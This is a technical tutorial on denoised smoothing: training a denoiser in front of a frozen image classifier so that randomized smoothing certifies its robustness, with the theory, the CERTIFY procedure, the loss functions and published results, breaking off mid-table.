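# How to train a denoiser that makes a frozen image classifier certifiably robust

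## What is denoised smoothing, and why does an ordinary classifier need a denoiser?

Denoised smoothing makes an existing image classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input, without changing the classifier. A defender trains a second neural network, the denoiser, which takes an image with random noise and returns an image of the same size. To classify a picture, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh noise to each, passes every copy through the denoiser and then the classifier, and takes the most common class. The vote counts also give a distance around the picture within which the answer cannot change. Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Black-box Smoothing* (2020), which they retitled *Denoised Smoothing* later that year.

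Given a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a different class. Many proposed defences are heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that the prediction stays constant throughout some region around the input. In 2020, such a proof usually required a classifier trained for the purpose, often from scratch.

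That drawback is a problem for people who already have a good classifier, and Salman and colleagues considered two such cases. A company that sells image classification through an API (an interface to which customers send pictures and from which they receive labels) may want to offer a robust version of its model without having to maintain and validate two models. The company has full access, meaning it can compute gradients through the network. A customer may also want robust predictions but has query-only access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. In both cases the classifier is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. Robustness matters even more for shared models, because a perturbation aimed at one large pretrained vision network can affect many tasks built on it, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes.

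### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The proof comes from randomized smoothing, an older technique for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee. Take any classifier f, which the literature calls the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often returns when Gaussian noise corrupts the input:

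g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + δ) = c], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise δ adds an independent Gaussian random number to every pixel value. Its standard deviation σ is the noise level, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose that f returns the leading class A with probability pA on these noisy copies, and the runner-up B with probability pB. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

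R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. R is the certified radius, measured in ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels out of 255, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

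The proof bounds how many votes an attacker can take from A. A perturbation η of length ‖η‖ moves the input from x to x + η, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The ratio between the Gaussian densities before and after the move depends only on position along the direction of η. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, of all the classifiers that give A a share pA of the votes at x, the one that loses the most A votes therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to η, with A's region on the side the cloud moves away from. For that classifier the problem is one-dimensional, and A's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖η‖/σ). The same reasoning shows that B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖η‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as the lower limit on its share exceeds the upper limit on B's, which rearranges to ‖η‖ < R.

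Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from the vote probabilities alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is some classifier with the same probabilities as f whose smoothed prediction changes. A particular neural network may well be robust beyond R, but proving it would take more information about the network.

### From votes to a certificate

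Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for this, CERTIFY, takes a small sample size n0, a large sample size n and a permitted failure rate α.

1. Run f on n0 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, a number that the true probability exceeds with confidence 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution exactly.
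4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the candidate won the small sample partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its lead. The formula in step 4 is simpler than the one for R because CERTIFY sets pB to 1 − pA instead of estimating it. This assumes the worst case, in which every vote not cast for A goes to a single rival. The assumption usually lowers the radius only slightly, since Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes tend to go to one runner-up. If the true values of pA and pB were 0.90 and 0.05, the simpler formula at σ = 0.25 would give a radius of 0.32, while the full formula would give 0.37.

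With σ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, a candidate that receives 9,000 votes has a raw share of 0.900 and a lower bound of about 0.890. Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, so the certified radius is about 0.31. With 5,100 votes the candidate would still have a majority, but the lower bound would be about 0.495 and CERTIFY would abstain. Any certificate requires roughly 5,155 of the 10,000 votes.

The number of votes, n, also limits the certified radius. The radius is largest when all n votes agree, which happens with probability pⁿ if the true probability of the winning class is p. The lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals α, which is α^(1/n), so no image can receive a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, the maximum radii are as follows.

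| Votes n | Lower bound if unanimous | Largest radius, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by less than a fifth. The ceiling is why, in nearly every published result in this area, certified accuracy declines gradually with radius and then drops to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes. At σ = 0.25, they certified 25% of images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0. Salman and colleagues used n0 = 100, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, so at σ = 0.25 they could not have certified a radius above 0.80 even with a perfect denoiser.

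Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. Standard accuracy is the same share at radius zero. These figures can be very slightly too high, because each certificate has a chance of up to α of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues computed a lower bound that corrects for this on 500 images from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its curve nearly matched the uncorrected one.

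The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier g, which the defender can only approximate. Prediction needs fewer votes than certification. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, while a certificate from 100,000 votes took 110 seconds. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot make g return a wrong class, but can push the vote close to an even split, so a prediction based on few votes will often end in an abstention.

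### Why noise defeats an ordinary classifier

A defender could smooth an off-the-shelf network directly, and the theorem would still apply. The certificates would be valid, but nearly all of them would be too small to be useful or would certify wrong answers.

An ordinary classifier needs a denoiser because the noise is so large. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, so at σ = 0.25 a typical draw of noise moves it by about 0.25 × √150,528, or 97, in ℓ2 distance. That is more than a hundred times the largest radius in the σ = 0.25 column above. The radius is so much smaller because the proof uses only the component of the noise along the attacker's direction, which has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixels. But the classifier has to handle all of the noise. In so many dimensions, almost no noisy copy lands near the original,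 and Cohen and colleagues observe that natural images and their noisy versions occupy practically separate regions of image space. A network trained only on clean pictures has had no examples from the noisy region, so there is no reason to expect it to classify noisy pictures correctly.

Salman and colleagues smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, without a denoiser. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 32% at radius 0.25, 4% at 0.5, 2% at 0.75 and zero from 1.0 onwards. The smoothed classifier that scored 4% had a standard accuracy of only 12%, so most of the accuracy was lost even without an adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed ResNet-110 had standard accuracies between 9% and 16%, where guessing gives 10%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the same sharp loss on both datasets for classifiers trained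 only on clean images. In *Denoised smoothing*, an account for general readers, Salman gives the example of an elephant picture. A public vision service labels four of six noisy copies "cup", so the majority vote is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on images with Gaussian noise. Each time a training image comes up, they add noise at level σ, keep the true label, and train as usual on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of the probability that f votes correctly on x + δ, but a vote is either right or wrong, so it provides no useful gradient. They therefore replace the vote with the network's softmax probability for the correct label, which varies smoothly. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-probability over noise draws is a lower bound on the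 resulting objective. This average is the negative of the cross-entropy on noisy images, so reducing the cross-entropy raises the bound.

Training with Gaussian noise works well. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a standard accuracy of 67% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1.00, standard accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 38% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2.0. The training noise should match the noise used in the vote. Certified accuracy fell when the two differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. An ordinary classifier is the extreme case of too little, because it is trained with none.

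But the method produces a new classifier, and each noise level needs its own. Training one ImageNet model took Cohen and colleagues about three days on four graphics cards. The API provider could pay for this but would then have several models to maintain. The customer can't retrain the classifier without access to its weights.

### Putting the denoiser inside the vote

Salman and colleagues leave f alone and change its input. Write D for the denoiser. The base classifier is now the composition of the two networks, and the smoothed classifier becomes

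g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(D(x + δ)) = c], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Denoised smoothing first adds noise to the input, then the denoiser D removes as much of it as it can, so f receives an image close to the clean ones it was trained on. CERTIFY runs as before, with f(D(·)) in place of f(·). In the code that Salman, Sun and colleagues released, the same script certifies the same CIFAR-10 classifier with and without the defence, and the two commands differ only in the output file name and an argument that points to the denoiser. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers this way.

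The certificates require almost nothing of D. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any function from images to classes, deterministic or random, and f(D(·)) is such a function for any D. The proof uses only the vote probabilities and the shape of the Gaussian noise distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this property model-agnostic and treats the certificate as a function of the probability alone. The certificates hold even if D minimises a sensible loss poorly or not at all, its training never converged, or the attacker has a copy of its weights. Earlier defences that cleaned up the input with a denoiser had no such proof, and attackers broke them.

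A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within a given radius, but whether the label is correct depends on the denoiser and classifier. Suppose the denoiser D returns the same grey square for every input. The classifier then gives every noisy image the same label, say "envelope". The vote is always unanimous, so with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes, CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.80 for every image. These certificates are all valid, because no perturbation can change the label. But certified accuracy on ImageNet would be only about 0.1%, the share of images that do show envelopes.

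Even a denoiser with no training can help. Cohen and colleagues consider shrinking a large image by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so a classifier that handles noise level σ on small images can handle 2σ on large ones if the averaging step comes first. The prediction stays the same and the certified radius doubles. Cohen and colleagues used this to argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, but the averaging step also acts as a denoiser, and the theorem covers it in the same way.

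D must be a fixed rule that acts on the noisy copy alone, and every copy must count in the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of step after adding noise. A projection, a classifier or a randomised repair of the image acts identically wherever the noise is centred, so the ordinary certificate remains valid. Discarding some noisy copies and counting votes only among the rest can invalidate it, because the share of copies kept can change as the attacker moves the input. If nine in ten copies are discarded and a class wins nine-tenths of the remainder, the reported probability is 0.9, but the proof applies to the probability that a copy is both kept and assigned to that class, which is 0.09. The paper's smallest counterexample has inputs on a line, σ = 1 and a filter that keeps only confident predictions.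 The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19 at a point where the label changes 0.10 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total repairs the certificate and gives a radius of exactly 0.10 in this example. Someone who drops badly denoised images from the vote could make the same mistake without noticing.

The guarantee also applies only to the full system of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote. An attacker who can send pictures straight to the frozen classifier will fool it as easily as before. A provider that wants protection has to route its traffic through the vote, which takes one run of both networks per noisy copy, or 10,100 runs for one certificate at Salman and colleagues' settings. The certified class is the winner of the vote, which may differ from what f would return for the clean picture.

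Training the denoiser therefore affects only which class wins and by what margin, and the margin determines the radius. At σ = 0.25 with 10,000 votes, the certified radius is about 0.05 if the correct class gets 6,000 votes, 0.31 if it gets 9,000, and 0.55 if it gets 9,900. On ImageNet, the denoisers that Salman and colleagues trained with full access to the classifier raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%.

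## Why is training the denoiser to restore pixels not enough?

The most direct way to train a denoiser is to have it recover the original picture. Take a clean image x, add Gaussian noise δ at level σ, run the denoiser D on the result, and measure how far its output lies from x. The reconstruction loss averages the squared distance over the training images and the noise draws:

L_MSE = E‖D(x + δ) − x‖², where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

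Mean squared error (MSE), the most common loss in image denoising, requires no labels or classifier. A defender can therefore train the denoiser D on any suitable images and put it in front of any model that accepts them, including one they can only query. Salman and colleagues trained one denoiser per noise level σ and used the same σ in training and in the vote.

Salman and colleagues took their denoisers from earlier work. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues designed DnCNN (*Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, 2016), a stack of 17 convolutional layers, nearly all with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. The layers estimate the noise, and subtracting this estimate from the input gives the denoised picture. A noisy picture is much closer to the clean picture than to the noise, so layers that produced the picture directly would have to learn something close to copying their input. Zhang and colleagues found that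 training converged faster and more stably when the layers estimated the noise instead. The squared error is the same either way, since an error in the noise estimate causes an equally large error in the picture. With 17 layers, each output pixel depends on a patch of 35 × 35 input pixels, which is larger than a whole CIFAR-10 picture but only about 2% of an ImageNet picture.

MemNet (Tai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) is much deeper, with 80 convolutional layers arranged in blocks. Each block applies the same small group of layers several times. A layer of 1 × 1 filters, called a gate, then mixes the results with the outputs of all earlier blocks, so fine detail from early layers can reach the end of the network. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried MemNet, DnCNN and a version of DnCNN with 128 filters per layer, but did not claim that these were the best denoisers available. On ImageNet,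 they used only DnCNN because graphics memory was limited. Training it there on the reconstruction loss took about nine hours on four graphics cards.

### The best reconstruction is an average

The weakness of the reconstruction loss comes from the output that minimises it. Suppose D receives a noisy image y. Many clean images could have produced it. Let m(y) be the average of those images, each weighted by its probability given y. For any output d that the denoiser might return, the expected squared error is

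E[‖x − d‖² | y] = E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y] + ‖d − m(y)‖².

The cross term vanishes because x − m(y) averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on d, so the best output is d = m(y), the conditional mean of the clean image given the noisy one. A rule that minimises the error for every y also minimises the overall loss (*Denoising*, 2024). As a denoiser trained on this loss improves, its output gets closer to m(y).

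The weight of each candidate image is proportional to its frequency among clean images multiplied by exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²). When σ is small, candidates close to y receive nearly all the weight and the average resembles a single picture. As σ grows, the weight spreads over more varied candidates. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an equivalent expression, known as Tweedie's formula:

m(y) = y + σ²∇ log p_σ(y),

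where p_σ is the probability density of noisy images. The ideal denoiser thus moves y towards regions where noisy images are more common. Diffusion models, a family of image generators, learn to estimate the same average.

An average of realistic pictures need not be realistic. If the noise makes the position of a sharp edge uncertain by a few pixels, the edge falls in a slightly different place in each candidate picture, and the average shows a gradual ramp. If the noise hides the directions of individual hairs in a patch of fur, the hairs average out to a smooth brown area. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) demonstrates the effect on grids of handwritten digits with Gaussian noise. The squared-error minimiser returned blurred grey shapes, although the originals were black and white. A classifier that tells dog breeds apart partly by their fur loses some of its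 evidence when the fur is smoothed, and its training set contained few pictures like this.

### A toy case

The following illustration replaces the picture with a single number. The clean input x is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and σ = 1. The frozen classifier returns "plus" above 0.5, "minus" below −0.5, and "other" in between. "Other" stands for all the classes that a blurred picture might resemble. The conditional mean is

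m(y) = (e^y − e^−y)/(e^y + e^−y) = tanh(y).

Suppose x is +1. The value tanh(y) exceeds 0.5 when y exceeds 0.549, which happens with probability 0.67. By the formula in CERTIFY, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.67), or 0.45. Now replace the denoiser with sign(y), which returns +1 for any positive y and −1 for any negative y. The classifier is right whenever y is positive, which has probability 0.84, so the radius rises to 1.00. But sign(y) is off by 2 whenever it is wrong, so its mean squared error is 4 × 0.1587, or 0.63, compared with 0.45 for tanh(y). The reconstruction loss is therefore lower for tanh(y), even though sign(y) gives the larger certified radius.

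| Denoiser | Mean squared error | Probability of the right class | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(y) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| sign(y) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| tanh(y), moved just past ±0.5 when it falls between them | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The denoiser in the last row returns tanh(y) unless the classifier would label that value "other", in which case it returns a value just outside the band with the same sign as y. This correction more than doubles the certified radius and adds only 0.02 to the squared error. Training on reconstruction loss would still remove it, because the loss is lower without it.

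CERTIFY's assumption that all the remaining votes go to one rival does not explain the gap. With the true share of votes for "other", the radius for tanh(y) would be 0.54, and the smoothed prediction actually changes at a distance of 0.70, both well below 1.00.

The gap arises because the classifier is frozen. The output tanh(y) has the same sign as y, so it loses no information about the class. A defender who could move both of the classifier's thresholds to zero would get a probability of 0.84 with tanh(y) or with no denoiser. Lecuyer and colleagues put a denoiser trained on reconstruction loss in front of a classifier in 2018, but they then fine-tuned the classifier, as Salman and colleagues point out. The size of the gap also depends on the width of the "other" band, which is arbitrary here, and measuring how much a real classifier loses would take an experiment.

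Always returning the most probable clean image, as sign(y) does, works here but can fail in other cases. Blau and Michaeli analysed nearly the same example, with 0 as a third possible value of x. If 0 is rare enough, it is never the most probable value, so the denoiser never returns it. In their digit experiment, which included some blank images, the most probable image was increasingly often blank as the noise grew, so a vote over such outputs would be stable but often wrong.

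### Cleaner pictures, weaker certificates

Salman and colleagues saw the same conflict in photographs. At σ = 1.0, a denoiser trained on reconstruction loss produced a cleaner image from a noisy elephant picture than a denoiser fine-tuned through a classifier did. The fine-tuned denoiser's output contained "strange artifacts", but it gave higher certified accuracy. They judged the pictures by eye and reported no measure of image quality, so the comparison shows only that the denoiser with the cleaner-looking output did not have better certificates. Denoisers trained on reconstruction loss still did much better than no denoiser. They even beat those trained on stability loss in one setting, at small radii on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.50 and query-only access, though a defender would get higher certified accuracy at those radii by choosing a lower noise level.

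An earlier experiment measured how much accuracy under Gaussian noise is lost by training a denoiser only for reconstruction. In *When Image Denoising Meets High-Level Vision Tasks*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) put a denoiser in front of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they kept fixed. They trained one version of the denoiser on squared error alone. They trained the other on squared error plus 0.25 times the classifier's cross-entropy on the true label, passing the gradients back through the classifier to the denoiser. The table gives the percentage of noisy ImageNet pictures that VGG-16 classified correctly, with noise levels converted to the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

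| Noise level σ | No denoiser | Squared error alone | Squared error and classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 62.4 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
| 0.12 | 44.4 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
| 0.18 | 24.3 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.24 | 11.4 | 50.1 | 59.2 |

Restoring pixels recovered most of the lost accuracy at every noise level. Adding the classification term raised accuracy further, by 1.6 points at the lowest noise level and 9.1 at the highest. This pattern would be expected if averaging over more varied candidates removes more of what the classifier needs. A better pixel denoiser might narrow the gap, but CBM3D, which uses no neural network, scored within 0.6 points of the squared-error network at every noise level. Liu and colleagues did not compute certificates, but the accuracy they measured on single noisy copies is close to what a certificate depends on, because it is the probability of a correct vote, averaged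 over images.

The classification term doesn't have to come from the classifier in use. Liu and colleagues trained a denoiser with a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of a picture, and it still brought VGG-16 to 57.0% at σ = 0.24. The segmentation network and VGG-16 both had VGG-based designs, so this is weak evidence that the benefit would carry over to a very different classifier.

### How small errors grow inside a classifier

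Blur is one reason pixel error predicts classification poorly. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found another while training denoisers to remove adversarial perturbations instead of Gaussian noise. They defended Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with two denoisers trained on pixel error. One was an autoencoder, which compresses the picture through a narrow middle layer. The other was a U-net, which adds direct connections that carry fine detail past that layer. They tested both on adversarial pictures made without taking the denoiser into account.

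When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255, the U-net reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error (0.0360), yet raised accuracy to 36.7%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's activations on clean and denoised pictures at each layer, dividing the size of the difference by the size of the clean activation. With a denoiser trained to restore pixels, this relative difference was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. In the top layers it was nearly as large as for adversarial pictures with no denoising, and much larger than for pictures with random noise.

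Liao and colleagues then changed the loss to compare the classifier's final scores for the clean and denoised pictures, before conversion to probabilities, instead of comparing pixels. With the same U-net and attacks, accuracy rose to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean pictures was 76.2%, against 76.7% without a denoiser. The denoised pictures contained more pixel-level noise than the adversarial ones. They concluded that the denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added a new one that pushed the classifier towards the right answer.

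This mechanism probably matters less in denoised smoothing. Liao and colleagues' denoisers left part of a perturbation that the attacker had designed to grow inside a network, while random noise grew far less in the same measurements. The leftover error in denoised smoothing comes from Gaussian noise and blur, so Liu and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to its size. In both settings, though, two errors of equal size in pixels can have very different effects on a classifier.

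Recent papers on image restoration report similar mismatches between how clear a picture looks and how well a network recognises what is in it. In *Restore What Matters*, a 2026 paper on recognition from images distorted by air turbulence, restoration made some pictures visibly clearer but lowered their similarity scores. The share of searches with the right match in the top 20 fell from 87.2% to 86.5%. With a video-selection step and joint training with the recogniser, it was 87.4%. These differences are small, and restoration alone helped slightly on one-to-one matching. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) shows a detector missing a sofa in the original high-quality picture but finding it after restoration trained for the task, so a faithful copy of the original is not always the best input for a network.

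### Why Liao's defence failed and a certificate does not

Liao and colleagues' denoiser won a 2017 competition on adversarial defence, but a later attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran a standard gradient attack through both. The original high scores were measured only against attackers who did not take the denoiser into account.

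In denoised smoothing, the denoiser D only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. The attacker cannot change the distribution of this noise, and the certificate holds for any D, so a stronger attack cannot overturn it.

The certificate also covers much smaller changes than Liao and colleagues' defence appeared to withstand. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet picture by 4 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, while the largest radius Salman and colleagues could certify at σ = 0.25 was 0.80. The attack that broke the earlier defence could therefore lie far outside the region that denoised smoothing certifies.

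### The tradeoff in theory

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) described the general conflict between restoration and recognition in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*. Let C(M, P) be the lowest error rate that a fixed classifier can reach with any restoration method that keeps the average distortion relative to the original at or below M and the difference between the distributions of restored and original images at or below P. They proved that C never increases when either limit is relaxed, and that it is convex for the usual measures of difference between distributions.

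The first part follows almost immediately, because looser limits allow every method that tighter limits do. Convexity follows because choosing at random between two restoration methods averages their distortions and their error rates. Convexity means that if accuracy and fidelity do conflict, a given reduction in distortion lowers accuracy most when distortion is already low. But a constant function also satisfies both conditions, so the theorem alone does not show that a conflict exists in any particular case.

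Liu, Zhang and Xiong trained denoisers on handwritten digits with Gaussian noise at σ = 1 to minimize a weighted sum of squared error, a penalty for unnatural-looking output and a fixed classifier's cross-entropy. Lower classification error came with higher distortion, less natural digits, or both. Some digits became easier for the researchers to identify even as they looked less like real handwriting, though they judged this informally from a few examples.

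They also proved that no restoration step can lower the error rate of the best possible classifier for the noisy images. They therefore advise defenders who know the noise distribution and can train the classifier to skip restoration and train on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did. A defender who must keep a fixed classifier should include its classification error in the restoration network's loss. This second recommendation applies to denoised smoothing, where the defender knows the noise exactly but cannot change the classifier. The stability loss follows it by comparing the classifier's output on the denoised image with the label the classifier gives the clean image.

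## How do the stability and classification losses train a denoiser through a fixed classifier?

Both losses score a denoised image by how well the frozen classifier recognises it, and neither compares pixels. Write F(x) for the classifier's softmax output, a list of class probabilities that sum to 1, and f(x) for the class with the highest probability. For a clean image x with true label y, the losses are

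L_STAB = E[−log F_f(x)(D(x + δ))]

L_CLF = E[−log F_y(D(x + δ))], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The subscript on F indicates which class's probability is used, and the average is over training images and noise draws. The stability loss (STAB) uses the classifier's predicted label for the clean image as the target, while the classification loss (CLF) uses the true label. Salman and colleagues used the stability loss for their main results and tested the classification loss in an appendix.

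### One training step

1. Take a clean training image x and choose the target class, f(x) for the stability loss or y for the classification loss.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise at level σ.
3. Run the denoiser on the noisy image to get x̂ = D(x + δ).
4. Run the frozen classifier on x̂. Its last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p.
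5. Compute the loss, −log of the target's probability.
6. Work backwards through the classifier to find how the loss changes with each pixel of x̂, then through the denoiser to find how it changes with each of the denoiser's weights θ.
7. Adjust θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave the classifier's weights alone.

In practice the defender averages the gradient over a batch of images before each adjustment. The chain rule gives step 6 as a product of three factors:

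∇_θ L = J_Dᵀ J_fᵀ (p − t).

The vector t has a 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. J_f contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels of x̂, and J_D contains the derivatives of those pixels with respect to θ. The loss can be written as −z_c + log Σ exp(z_j), where c is the target class. Its derivative with respect to z_j is p_j − 1 if j is the target and p_j otherwise, which gives the factor p − t.

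Suppose there are three classes, the classifier's output is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the first class is the target. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so the denoiser's weights change to raise the first logit and lower the other two, mainly the second. If the output were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the loss would be 0.02 and the gradient only (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). Images that the classifier already recognises despite the noise therefore have little effect on the denoiser.

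Multiplying by J_fᵀ turns these three numbers into one number per pixel. With the reconstruction loss, the corresponding vector is 2(x̂ − x), which pulls every pixel towards its original value whether or not the classifier depends on it. With the stability and classification losses, a pixel error that leaves the logits unchanged produces no gradient, so training does not push the denoiser to correct it. This is a likely source of the artefacts in the fine-tuned denoisers' pictures.

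An attacker computes the same kind of pixel gradient to fool the classifier. The fast gradient sign method, an attack that Liao and colleagues used to make training data, shifts each pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The defender instead uses the gradient to change the denoiser's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and those weights then apply to every image.

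Freezing the classifier avoids computing gradients for its weights, but the backward pass still has to cross every layer, so the defender needs access to the weights and enough memory for the intermediate activations. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations and, in training mode, keep updating running averages of what passes through them. A defender who leaves them in that mode will change the classifier even with every weight fixed.

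### From the loss to the vote

Unlike pixel error, cross-entropy is directly connected to the certificate. If the classifier picks a class other than the target for a noisy copy, the target's probability is at most one half, so the loss on that copy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the loss for an image averages L over the noise, at most a share L/0.693 of the votes can go to other classes. An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees the target at least 85.6% of the votes, which at σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.27 before allowing for sampling error.

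The bound is loose, because a wrong vote often adds far more than 0.693 to the loss and correct votes add to it too. But it implies that as either loss on an image approaches zero, the vote approaches unanimity. With the stability loss, the votes go to the label that the classifier gives the clean image, whether or not that label is correct.

A defender can check a denoiser's progress without computing certificates. Salman and colleagues' released code includes a script that measures how well the denoiser reconstructs images and, with a classifier attached, the accuracy of the combined model under Gaussian noise.

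### The classifier's label or the true label

The two targets differ only where the classifier gets the clean image wrong. Suppose the output is again (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the first class is the true one, but the classifier also chooses the second class for the clean image. The classification loss is still 1.61, and it trains the denoiser to change the denoised image until the classifier labels it correctly. The stability loss targets the second class, so its value is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and its gradient is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1). It trains the denoiser to increase the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class.

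True labels may have only a limited advantage over the classifier's clean predictions as training targets, even though certified accuracy counts a stable mistake as a failure. To correct a mistake the classifier makes on a clean image, the denoiser has to work from a noisy copy and supply evidence that the classifier missed in the clean one. It may manage this on training images by memorising them, which would not help on new ones. Such mistakes are also fairly rare in training, because a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on the images it learned from.

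The stability loss needs no true labels, so a defender can train on any suitable images, but it requires running the classifier one extra time on each clean image. It also suits a provider that has already validated its classifier and wants the robust version to agree with the original.

Salman and colleagues compared the two losses on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and commercial vision services, using the same training settings for both. Certified accuracy was comparable throughout, and the stability loss sometimes did slightly better. That slight advantage could be due to chance, since they report the best of several training runs. A defender can therefore train the denoiser without labels while losing little or no certified accuracy.

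An earlier experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests the same for adversarial perturbations. Besides their label-free loss on the classifier's logits, they tried cross-entropy with the true label. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy in percent. "Familiar" attacks targeted networks also used to generate the training attacks, while "new" attacks targeted a network held out from training.

| Test pictures | No denoiser | Label-free loss | True labels |
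|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| Familiar attacks, up to 4 levels per pixel | 14.5 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Familiar attacks, up to 16 levels | 14.4 | 69.2 | 73.2 |
| New attacks, up to 4 levels | 61.2 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| New attacks, up to 16 levels | 41.0 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Training with true labels raised accuracy by 4.0 points against the stronger familiar attacks but lowered it slightly on clean pictures and new attacks. Liao and colleagues considered the differences insignificant. The denoiser trained with true labels may have adapted more closely to its training attacks, but the two versions also used different forms of loss, so the labels may not be the cause.

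### Reconstruction first, stability second

Salman and colleagues also trained a denoiser on pixel error and then fine-tuned it on the stability loss, a recipe they call STAB+MSE. The second stage leaves out the pixel error, so only the short schedule and small learning rate keep the denoiser near its starting point. Liu, Wen and colleagues had instead minimised a weighted sum of pixel error and classification loss throughout training.

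The table shows how much compute one training run takes at one noise level. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The CIFAR-10 runs used one P100 graphics card, and the ImageNet runs used four V100s.

| Dataset and denoiser | Reconstruction loss | Added by stability fine-tuning | Stability loss from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
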